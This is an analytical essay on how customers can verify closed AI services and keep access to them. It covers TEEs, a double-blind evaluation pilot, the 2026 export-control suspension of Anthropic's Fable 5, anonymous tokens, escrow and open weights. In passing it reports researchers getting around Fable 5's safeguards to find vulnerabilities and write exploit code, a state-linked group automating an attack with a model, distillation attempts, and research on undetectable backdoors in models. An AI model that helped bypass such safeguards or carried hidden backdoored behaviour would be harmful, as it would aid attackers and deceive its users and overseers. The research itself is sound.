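Providers have their own reasons to adopt TEEs. The forum essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. It points out that a provider cannot hand over requests it cannot read, even under a subpoena, and that the same protections make weights harder to steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends confidential computing for models whose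 theft would be especially dangerous. The technology that could let customers check a closed-weight model therefore also helps its developer remain the only holder of the weights.

### The cost in speed

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one Nvidia H100 running Llama 3 8B. With one request at a time, the TEE cut output by 15 per cent, from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to a busy commercial service, it cut output by 3 per cent, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. The wait for the first token rose from 65 to 71 milliseconds with one request and from 68 to 79 milliseconds with 64 requests.

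These figures come from a small model on one chip. The largest models run on many accelerators, and the links between those chips need protection too. Google says its design can do this at scale, serving its most advanced models at millions of requests per second, but it gives no figure for the slowdown. Even if the overhead for a large model were several times what Cai and colleagues found, it would be far smaller than the overhead of proving every answer.

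### Secret tests on secret models

TEEs also allow the kind of test that structured transparency aims for, in which a company's model and an evaluator's questions both stay secret. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a procedure in which two organisations each kept their real asset on their own server and offered a fake one in the same format. A researcher used the fakes to write the test program. Both organisations then read, approved and signed the program, and could check the attestation of an H100 machine in Microsoft's cloud. The real assets were encrypted and sent to that machine, the program ran, the researcher received the result, and the machine shut down. The process took 28 minutes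 with everyone on one call. Moving the data and running the test took just over a minute, and agreeing on the computation took most of the rest.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes that organisations could apply this approach at scale today. The demonstration supports a more modest claim, because it used stand-ins for private assets. The model was GPT-2, whose weights have been public since 2019, and the questions were five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 test did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

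A second pilot did use real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, used questions that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own set.

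The design also lets each side hide parts of its program, as long as the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out. Google could not make all of Gemini's software follow this rule in time, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. The operating system's builds were not reproducible because they took private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation reports. Trask, Messing and colleagues disclose all three weaknesses. The evaluators were well protected against careless leaks and curious employees, but they still had to trust Google as an organisation because it supplied the model, the cloud and the verification service.

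Secrecy during the test also does not show that the score applies to Google's public service. To show that, Google would have to publish a commitment to the weights that ran in the TEE and prove that the service uses the same weights.

### Trust in the chip maker

Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a TEE as a system that the machine's owner and the chip's maker could defeat only by colluding. This adds real protection when they are separate companies, but much less when one company is both owner and maker. For example, Apple designs the chips in its own data centres, and Google designs the accelerators that run Gemini.

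Anderson and colleagues argue that some trust in the hardware's designer is unavoidable, because whoever designs a chip that handles readable data can build in a hidden way to extract it. Computing on encrypted data would avoid this risk, but they consider it many orders of magnitude too slow for AI.

The maker's keys are another weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who steals or breaks an attestation key can sign false reports, which would make a machine look genuine whatever software it runs. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 add to this risk, because attestation reports commonly carry elliptic-curve signatures. If Valsorda's inference about 256-bit curves is right, an attacker might be able to forge some reports without stealing a key. Replacing a signature scheme may also take longer when part of it is built into a chip.

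Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated the protections of several widely used TEEs. Intel and AMD have replied that such attacks fall outside the threats their products are meant to resist. That answer is reasonable for a customer worried about other programs on a shared server, but inadequate for checking a provider, because the provider may own the server and can work on it undisturbed for months.

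Apple plans for physical attackers. It takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing the machine, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when servers arrive at the data centre. It also spreads requests across servers so that a single compromised one sees only a small share. These measures make sense against outsiders and rogue staff, but Apple carries them out itself. Anthropic's design leaves the physical security of the data centre to its cloud suppliers.

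Harack judges that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it would be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. That seems about right for model substitution. A provider that only wants to save on computing would have to tamper with its own servers and involve several employees, any of whom could expose it, for a modest saving. For a provider or government seeking lasting control of advanced AI, the same effort would be small compared with the gain.

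### Whether chip makers become a point of capture

If attestation became the normal way to verify AI services, a few companies would decide which machines count as trustworthy. Intel and AMD make the processors that most of the systems described here rely on, and Nvidia makes many of the accelerators. Some of these companies also check the reports. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that its service uses Intel Trust Authority to judge whether a report is authentic, so for machines with Intel processors, Intel both makes the chip and verifies its report.

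A chip maker in this position could falsely certify a machine and so help a provider deceive its customers. It could also refuse to certify machines, which would matter little today because most customers never ask for attestation. But if hospitals or regulators came to require it, a maker could drive a small cloud company out of the market by refusing to certify its servers.

Neither power lets the chip maker use anyone's model. A hidden way to get data out of the TEE could, because the model's weights are readable inside it. Someone might notice such a flaw, since every customer gets the same hardware, but few people can inspect a modern processor.

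Apple's requirement of two independent vendors is a sensible defence against a single dishonest company but a weaker one against a government. Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI are all American companies, and a government able to compel both a provider and its chip suppliers could force the collusion that attestation assumes will not happen. Customers could reduce their dependence on chip makers by combining attestation with occasional zero-knowledge proofs, which do not rely on the chip and could expose a false report.

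Everyone already depends on chipmakers for hardware, and attestation makes them depend on the same companies to verify what software is running. It makes fraud by an ordinary provider much harder, but it is least reliable when the party seeking control is a state or a company that makes its own hardware.

### Other machines and future access

An attestation report describes only one machine. A provider can run a fully attested service in one data hall and a stronger, undisclosed model in the next, and reports from the first hall will not reveal that model. Ruling out an undisclosed model would mean accounting for all of the provider's chips. The provider could also give attested answers to customers who ask for them and use a cheaper model for everyone else.

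Two users of the same attested model may not have equal access either, because the provider can give one of them more computing time. The measured software could enforce the same limits for everyone, but a favoured user could still use a different machine.

A hardware report also doesn't guarantee that the machine will keep running. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that the party hosting a TEE has one special privilege, the ability to turn it off. In designs that keep the weights encrypted, whoever runs the key server can also end the service by withholding the keys. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping that server offline except when the weights need decrypting.

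TEEs also let a developer install a closed-weight model on a customer's premises without revealing the weights. The developer could still end access by refusing to release the decryption key the next time the machine restarts.

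## Promises that access will continue

Proofs and hardware reports help customers judge the answers a provider sends, but they don't help once the provider stops answering. In June 2026, everyone who used Anthropic's two newest models lost access to them.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending software against attack, could use it. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models,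 including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for every customer that day but kept its older models running.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Everyone therefore lost access to the models, including Americans, whom the order did not cover, and customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

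The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including much weaker ones and a competitor's, could produce the same demonstration. This is the company's account of its own product, and the directive gave no details of the security concern.

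The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department let more than 100 companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return worldwide the next day, after a 19-day absence. It returned with a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 notifies the user when a request is blocked and passes it to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

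Anthropic also made promises to the government, including early access to future models and computing power for official tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, describes these security commitments as a condition for lifting the licence requirement.

### Who gets the restricted models

Government influence over access outlasted the directive. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in writing that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

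Later that month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the organisations that received their restricted cybersecurity models. The companies had previously chosen them on their own. The White House replied that participation is voluntary.

That reply is correct on paper. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a framework for examining advanced models before release, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing. The legal journal Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without statutory authority. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the framework voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what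 happened to Anthropic. This seems to describe the companies' position better, since export controls are compulsory and the government had just shown that it would use them on a model already on sale. The think tank does concede that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to leading AI companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, gives the government 30 days to review them, and excludes open models. The administration did not publish the framework, and Fortune (2026) noted that the thresholds and the list of "trusted partners" who get early access were also secret. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that in September companies were seeking a place on that list amid general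 confusion about the programme. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reported that the White House also wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK institute tested them. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still found no public text and no clear answer about which models the framework covers.

Ordinary customers have kept their access since July. Fable 5.1 went on general sale at the start of September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Because the list of who has access to the restricted models is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it is non-discriminatory. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that admits the Republican National Committee before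 an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Outsiders would have no way to notice if this happened.

### Why no proof can make a server answer

The provider controls the machines and can switch them off, whatever it has signed or committed to. If no answer arrives, the customer's software has no proof to check. The customer can distinguish a refusal from a slow network only by setting a time limit and treating any later answer as a refusal.

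Cryptographers have studied a simpler version of this problem, called fair exchange. Two parties who distrust each other want to swap digital items, such as a payment and an answer, so that either both get what they were promised or neither does. Whoever sends first risks getting nothing back, and sending the items in alternating pieces does not remove that risk. At the start neither party can reconstruct the other's item, and at the end both can. Some message must therefore give one party that ability before the other has it, and that party can cheat by sending nothing more.

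In 1999 Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved that no protocol can guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party. They showed that such a protocol would let computers reach agreement under conditions where Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had already proved that no protocol can guarantee it.

Richard Cleve had shown in 1986 that randomness does not solve the problem either. He considered two parties who flip a coin by exchanging messages, each with a fallback result in case the other stops responding. Before the first message the two fallbacks are unrelated, so they match half the time, and after the last message they always match. If the protocol has r rounds, the match rate has to rise from half to certainty within r steps, so in at least one round one party gains an advantage of roughly 1/r or more, which extra rounds can shrink but not remove. That party can see the likely result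 and quit if it is unwelcome.

Small steps work well enough for payments. Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, so a customer who paid after every hundred tokens would never have more than half a cent at stake. However, an exchange also counts as fair if neither side receives anything. A provider that refuses to start therefore breaks no rules, and even a perfect protocol would not have kept Fable 5 running.

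A trusted third party can make an exchange fair by collecting both items and handing them over together. In 1997 N. Asokan, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner described protocols in which the third party acts only after a complaint. To guarantee fairness, it must then be able to either produce the missing item or cancel what the other side received. It can easily cancel a payment, but to produce a missing answer from an AI model it needs the model's weights, enough chips to run them, and legal permission.

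Engineers usually deal with unresponsive machines by adding more hosts. If three hosts each fail 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all three are down at once only one millionth of the time. But in June, Anthropic's own service and the three clouds all lost Fable 5 at the same time, because one order covered the model wherever it ran. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, so a different model was a better backup than another host. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every program that called the suspended models and reroute it to another model, after checking that their contracts and validation rules allowed the substitute.

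A provider can also promise to fight in court any order to cut off access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers this. A court challenge could keep a service running if a judge suspended the order in time, but Anthropic had only hours to comply with the order it received.

### Anonymous access tokens

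A provider that cannot tell its customers apart cannot single one out. Blind signatures, which David Chaum proposed in 1982 for digital cash, let a customer pay under her own name and later use the service without revealing which customer she is. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses them for its single-use credentials.

The best-known version uses RSA signatures. It works with remainders, here after division by 33, although real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long:

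1. The provider publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. They fit together so that raising any number to the power 3 and then to the power 7 leaves the original number as the remainder.
2. *Blinding.* The customer invents a random serial number, whose hash in this example is 5. She also picks a random blinding number, 2, and computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7. She sends the 7 with her payment.
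3. *Signing.* The provider checks who is paying, raises 7 to its secret power and returns the remainder, 28.
4. *Unblinding.* The customer divides 28 by her blinding number and gets 14, which is the provider's signature on 5.
5. *Spending.* Later she sends the serial number and the 14 with a request, through a relay that hides her internet address. The provider computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is genuine. It records the serial number so that nobody can spend the token twice.

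The customer sends h·rᵉ, where h is the hash, r is a blinding number and e is the public exponent. The provider raises this to the secret exponent d and returns (h·rᵉ)ᵈ = hᵈ·r. The customer then divides by r to get the signature hᵈ.

The provider saw 7 and 28 at the sale and sees 5 and 14 when the customer spends the token. It cannot link the two pairs, because a token with hash 13 and blinding number 4 would also have produced the 7. If the key was made properly, no amount of computing power would let the provider link them. Someone who broke RSA could forge tokens but still could not identify past customers from these numbers.

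A provider could cheat by signing one customer's tokens with a special key and watching for them later. A public log of signing keys, like the logs of software measurements, would let customers check that they all have the same key. Even then, tokens prevent only some kinds of refusal:

| Ground for refusal | Can the provider still use it? |
|---|---|
| None, because it refuses everyone | Yes, but everyone notices |
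| The content of the request | Yes, if it or its filters can read the text |
| The buyer's name, when selling tokens | Yes, although tokens already sold still work |
| The customer's name, when answering | No |
| The customer's country | At the sale, or later if the customer connects without a relay |
| Membership of a small group | Yes, if the group has its own kind of token |

The content of a request can also reveal who sent it. A newspaper that asks a model to edit tomorrow's front page identifies itself to the provider, whatever token it uses. A small user base also limits anonymity. If a model has only a hundred approved users, the provider can narrow a token's holder to at most a hundred names.

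Tokens would not have helped in June. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign nationals, so, much like a provider with anonymous customers, it had to either serve everyone or cut everyone off, and it did the latter. Anonymous access is meant to deter refusals because a provider would lose too much by refusing everyone. That may deter a company that wants to punish a critic or hinder a competitor, but a company facing a legal order has stronger reasons to comply.

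The June case gives little support to the idea that a broad outage might put more pressure on the government to reverse its order, because Mythos 5, with far fewer users, began to return several days before Fable 5. Tokens would not affect the partner lists either, since the government approves an organisation before it gets any access.

### The case for identity checks

Anonymity conflicts with some of the best methods for preventing misuse. An attacker can divide a hacking operation into requests that each look harmless, and the provider may notice the pattern only if it can link them to one account. RUSI cites a case from late 2025 in which, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, partly to study attempts to get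 around the safeguards. Unlinkable tokens would make that data much less useful.

Sanctions law is another reason for checks, because it bars US providers from serving certain people and organisations, and they cannot comply without knowing who their customers are. The case is stronger for the most capable models. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and few people would want a developer to sell that ability to anyone with a token. RUSI accepts such vetting as reasonable, but objects that nobody has settled who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, or how an organisation that is denied access can appeal.

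Some checks don't require a person's full identity. A passport office could issue a digital credential that lets the holder prove her nationality with a zero-knowledge proof, without giving her name. With such a system, Anthropic might have kept serving Americans on 12 June. The proof would have to come from the person using the model, because a company's foreign employees can, as Greenberg Traurig warns, reach it indirectly through internal tools and automated agents.

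This would have improved availability for Americans but also made it easier to discriminate against everyone else. A government faces less resistance to excluding foreigners if its own citizens are not inconvenienced. Nationality checks therefore deserve more caution than checks on whether an applicant defends critical systems, even when the nationality checks reveal less about each person.

Cryptographers have also designed credentials that let a service block a user who misbehaved in an earlier session without learning the user's identity. These suit a general-purpose model with strong safeguards, since the provider can still ban a persistent attacker. But they give the provider back some of the power that tokens were meant to remove, because the provider decides what counts as misbehaviour. For a model like Mythos 5, published eligibility rules and a right of appeal seem more realistic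 than anonymity as protection against unfair refusal.

### Weights held in escrow

Software companies have long deposited source code with an agent who releases it to customers if the company fails. A developer could do the same with a secret model. It would publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights at launch, deposit an encrypted copy, and give the key to someone else, with instructions to release the key if the service stopped for a set time. A host that received the weights could then produce the missing answers itself, unlike an arbiter who can only refund payments.

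Customers would first need evidence that the deposit contained the right model. The agent could decrypt the file inside a trusted execution environment, hash it, and compare the hash with the published commitment. An agent with access to the weights could also try to reproduce a random sample of customers' recorded answers, which would help show whether the deposited model was the one they had been using. The deposit would have to include the serving software and every new version of the model. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in under three months, so an escrow with yearly deposits would usually hold an outdated model.

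A single holder of the key to a model's encrypted weights could sell it, lose it or be ordered not to use it. Several holders who must act together are harder to bribe, although one government may have authority over all of them. Someone also has to decide whether the service has stopped, because the encrypted file can't show this. One option is to require the developer to publish a signed message every few days, and to release the weights if the messages stop. That rule would give anyone who wanted the weights a reason to attack the service or block the messages.

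A 30-day trigger would not have released the weights in June, because service resumed after 19 days. A seven-day trigger would have released them on 19 June, and nobody could have recalled them when the dispute ended. The release would not have included the classifiers that screen requests to Fable 5. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, everyone who received the weights would have had something close to Mythos 5.

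The law would probably have prevented the release anyway. A keyholder in the United States who gave the weights to foreign nationals would have given them the access that the directive prohibited. A keyholder abroad would be harder to stop, but a government worried about foreign access would have good reason to forbid the deposit.

Running the model is more manageable for one institution than for the public. The size of Fable 5 is not public, but a model with 400 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 800 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill the memory of ten H100 chips. Renting sixteen such chips for 19 days, at an assumed $3 an hour each, would cost about $22,000. A large hospital could afford that, but it would be competing with thousands of other customers for the chips. No emergency host could take over a service with hundreds of millions of users within a week.

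A safer version gives the weights to a standby provider, which runs them on protected hardware with the classifiers attached and never publishes them. Access could still be revoked, unlike access to published weights, but the danger of misuse would be much smaller. A standby provider in the United States would have been subject to the same directive as Anthropic, and one abroad would presumably have needed a licence. The arrangement works better when a developer goes bankrupt or retires a model that its customers still need, because nobody then forbids the standby provider to run the model.

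### Financial bonds

A bond is money that a provider deposits and loses if it breaks a promise. An independent agent can hold it, or a program on a blockchain can pay it out automatically. Either way, someone has to establish that the provider failed to answer a request, and a customer cannot prove this alone because the provider can claim that the request never arrived.

A public ledger can settle disputes over whether a provider has stopped answering a customer's requests. The customer posts an encrypted request on the ledger, and the provider has, say, ten minutes to post an encrypted answer. If it doesn't, everyone can see that it missed the deadline, and the bond is paid out. The provider can defeat a false complaint by answering. It could also post a meaningless answer, so the rules should require a proof that the promised model produced it. The extra computation these proofs require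 is tolerable because customers use the ledger only after the normal service has failed.

A bond can deter a provider from ending access for commercial reasons. If dropping an unprofitable model would save the provider $50 million but forfeit $100 million, it will keep the model running. Like other penalties, a bond deters much less when a company is close to capturing AI capability.

A bond could have compensated customers in June if its terms had covered government orders. Contracts often excuse a party that the law prevents from performing, and a bond with that exception would have paid nothing. Without the exception, the provider is in effect insuring its customers against government orders, and all the claims would arrive at once. Paying $10 to each of 200 million users would cost $2 billion, which the provider would have to set aside for as long as the promise lasted and recover through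 higher prices. The risk of losing that money would not have kept Fable 5 online, because Anthropic could not legally keep serving foreign nationals and could not tell which users they were.

Compensation tied to the price of the service would also fall short of many customers' losses. At Fable's prices, a company that sends two billion tokens a month and receives 200 million pays $30,000 a month, so a refund for 19 days would be about $19,000. The company could lose far more in sales if its own product depended on the model. A larger payment would cover those losses but would not make up for the lost time, which matters more to a security team responding to an attack. The money is most useful for buying a substitute, and in June customers could choose among several capable models.

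## Published weights as access that cannot be withdrawn

Every arrangement for continued access to a secret model depends on someone who can later refuse it, whether the developer, a keyholder or a standby host. A developer that publishes its model's weights permanently gives up the power to refuse access to them.

### What a download secures

On 27 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put the weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so it fits on one two-terabyte disk and takes about three and a half hours to download at a gigabit per second. If Moonshot deleted the page or went bankrupt, a university with a copy could keep using the model, because the file needs no key from Moonshot. This guarantee holds even against a developer with unlimited money and computing power, because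 it assumes only that the developer cannot access other people's disks and that the university has machines to run the model.

Downloading the weights also lets the university check which model it has. Hugging Face lists a SHA-256 hash for each large file, which the university can compare with the hash of its own copy. Because the university then runs the file with its own software and system prompt, no provider can substitute another model. The university must still get the published hash from a source an attacker could not alter. Checking the hash also can't confirm what Moonshot's own service runs, which could be a different model under the same name.

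Publishing a model's weights protects users' access better against the developer than against a government. Suppose Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights before the directive of June 2026. Anyone with a copy and enough chips could have kept using the model, including the foreign nationals whom the directive barred. But the US government could still have ordered American cloud companies to stop serving it. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

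### Openness beyond the weights

Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". The distinction matters for verification because weights are only the end product of training. Developers can also publish the training data and training code, and chip makers can publish their designs.

| What is open | What an outsider can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model answers, and which internal numbers lead to each answer | What it learned from, and whether it has hidden behaviour |
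| Training data | Whether the data contains test questions, private records or planted examples | Whether the developer used exactly this data |
| Training code | What the training rewarded, and whether a small run gives similar results | Whether the developer used exactly this code |
| Chip design | Whether the design contains a hidden function | Whether the factory built that design |

The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes the weights, data and code for its OLMo models, so outsiders could in principle repeat the training. Hardly anyone could afford to do this for a frontier model. Rounding differences would also give even a faithful repeat slightly different weights, so its hash would not match that of the published weights, and a checker would have to compare the two models' behaviour instead.

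Access to a model's weights does little to show that it has none of the secret loyalties Forethought describes. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone can plant a backdoor in some simple kinds of model so that nobody can feasibly find it, even with access to the weights. Nobody has proved the same for large language models, but the result means that inspecting weights cannot be guaranteed to reveal hidden behaviour in every model.

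In *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that people increasingly depend on digital technology for their health, money and politics, and that closed systems let whoever controls them abuse that dependence. He wants every layer of the technology to be both open, so that others can read and reuse the design, and verifiable, so that users can confirm that the device in front of them follows it. Open software on a closed chip is not verifiable, because the chip could leak whatever the software processes. For security cameras in public places, Buterin suggests a legal right to pick one at random and take it apart, which university computing clubs could do as an exercise. He accepts that such openness is not realistic everywhere and would start where security matters most.

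By this standard Kimi K3 is only partly open, because its weights are published but it runs on accelerators whose designs Nvidia and Huawei keep secret. Buterin's argument is persuasive for a voting machine or a medical device, which can use slow, simple chips, but it is harder to apply to frontier AI, where the owner needs more chips if each one is slower.

Buterin does not treat irrevocable access as absolute either. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he reported polls in which most respondents preferred a ten-year delay of highly advanced AI to a monopoly over it. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considered an emergency brake if legal liability proves too weak. Large AI chips would stop working unless international bodies renewed their permission every week. Those bodies could then withdraw access to published weights from anyone running them at scale.

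### The memory a large model needs

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the French developer Mistral had published Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, late that month. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes at least thirteen H100s.

Thirteen accelerators have 1,040 gigabytes between them, which leaves 40 for working memory. Much of that holds numbers the model stores for each token of text. A model with 60 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer would need about a quarter of a megabyte per token, or roughly 25 gigabytes for a document of 100,000 tokens. Thirteen accelerators could handle one such document at a time. Servers commonly hold eight accelerators, so in practice the owner would use two servers, with room for about eleven documents.

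Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and SemiAnalysis lists its storage format as 4-bit. At half a byte each, the parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes, but the actual file is 1,560 gigabytes, partly because the format also stores scaling factors. A file of that size needs twenty accelerators, or three servers of eight. The model uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) puts the number at about 104 billion for K3.1 Pro, a successor of the same size. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory, because each token uses a different selection of parameters and all of them have to be ready.

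Renting 24 accelerators at an assumed $3 an hour each costs about $630,000 a year. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. At that rate, $630,000 would buy 63 billion tokens. A hospital that needs far fewer will pay much less if it buys them from a host, so most of the $630,000 would pay for independence from a host. A university or ministry might think that worth the money, but an ordinary household could not afford it.

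Individuals can run smaller models. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. Someone with a good home computer can therefore have irrevocable access to roughly last year's frontier capabilities.

### Access through hosting companies

Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* reports analysts' view that few users will run K3 on their own machines. Most will use it through a hosting company, which can close their accounts, read their requests or compress the model. Audits of companies hosting Llama and DeepSeek models found undisclosed differences at many of them.

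These customers are still better off than customers of a closed model. When Moonshot released K3's weights, seven companies offered the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A customer dropped by one host can move to another without changing models, and can test each host against the published weights. These customers' access therefore depends on competition between hosts, which protects them well against one company's decision but poorly against a government order covering all the hosts in a country.

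The licence gives Moonshot some power over those hosts. Any company that sells access to K3 and has revenue above $20 million in twelve months must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot can therefore refuse permission to the law-abiding companies through which most people would use the model, though it cannot delete anyone's copy. *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* reports that the parties had not yet agreed how to divide the revenue or audit token usage.

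### The lag behind closed models

If developers keep publishing the weights of models that are only months behind the frontier, no lead in publicly known capabilities lasts long, and a lead has to last to count as capture. Epoch AI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have each estimated how far published models lag behind the frontier.

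| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4, across five domains | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |

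The estimates show no clear trend. Epoch's overall figure rose by a month, while AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost half compared with private ones. It adds that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers protect their questions by using outside hosts, some of which run the models badly.

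Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to the best closed model than any earlier open model had. When Moonshot AI announced it on 23 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, all at 53. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Opus 5.5. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis ranked first.

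American open models are further behind. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. The Rundown AI reported that month that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent.

All these comparisons use closed models that outsiders can test, so open models may be much further behind the strongest unreleased ones. A few months would also matter more if AI took over AI research, as Forethought argues. At ten times the current pace, a four-month lag would represent as much progress as forty months do now. Published weights would still prevent anyone from keeping an old capability to themselves, but a four-month lead might be all a party needed.

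### Why developers publish, and why they might stop

Moonshot has no obligation to publish its next model. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the analyst Chan explains that US export controls have left Chinese laboratories short of advanced chips. Publishing a model lets other companies serve it on their own computers. This reason to publish would weaken if Chinese chips became plentiful, and Huawei has already announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own systems.

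Moonshot has also made its licence conditions stricter. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required large commercial users only to display the model's name, whereas the K3 licence requires large hosts to negotiate terms. For both K3 and K3.1 Pro, the company sold access for about eleven or twelve days before publishing the weights. A developer that trails the leaders gains users by publishing its weights and gives away little that customers could not buy elsewhere. If it overtook the leaders, publishing would give away its whole advantage, so the supply of new open models could end just as open models caught up.

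Open models may also owe part of their progress to closed ones through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In a statement of 27 July, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. In October, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models and added technical defences, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. If distillation is as important as Amodei suggests, a developer could widen its lead by keeping its best model off the market, because others cannot distil a model they cannot query. Open models would then fall behind as one developer pulled ahead, which is the situation in which people hoped open models would prevent capture.

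### Misuse and the removal of safeguards

Publishing weights also gives criminals and hostile states access that cannot be withdrawn. A closed provider can screen requests, watch for suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses after release. Anyone running published weights can leave out external filters, so the only remaining safeguards are the refusals the developer trained into the model.

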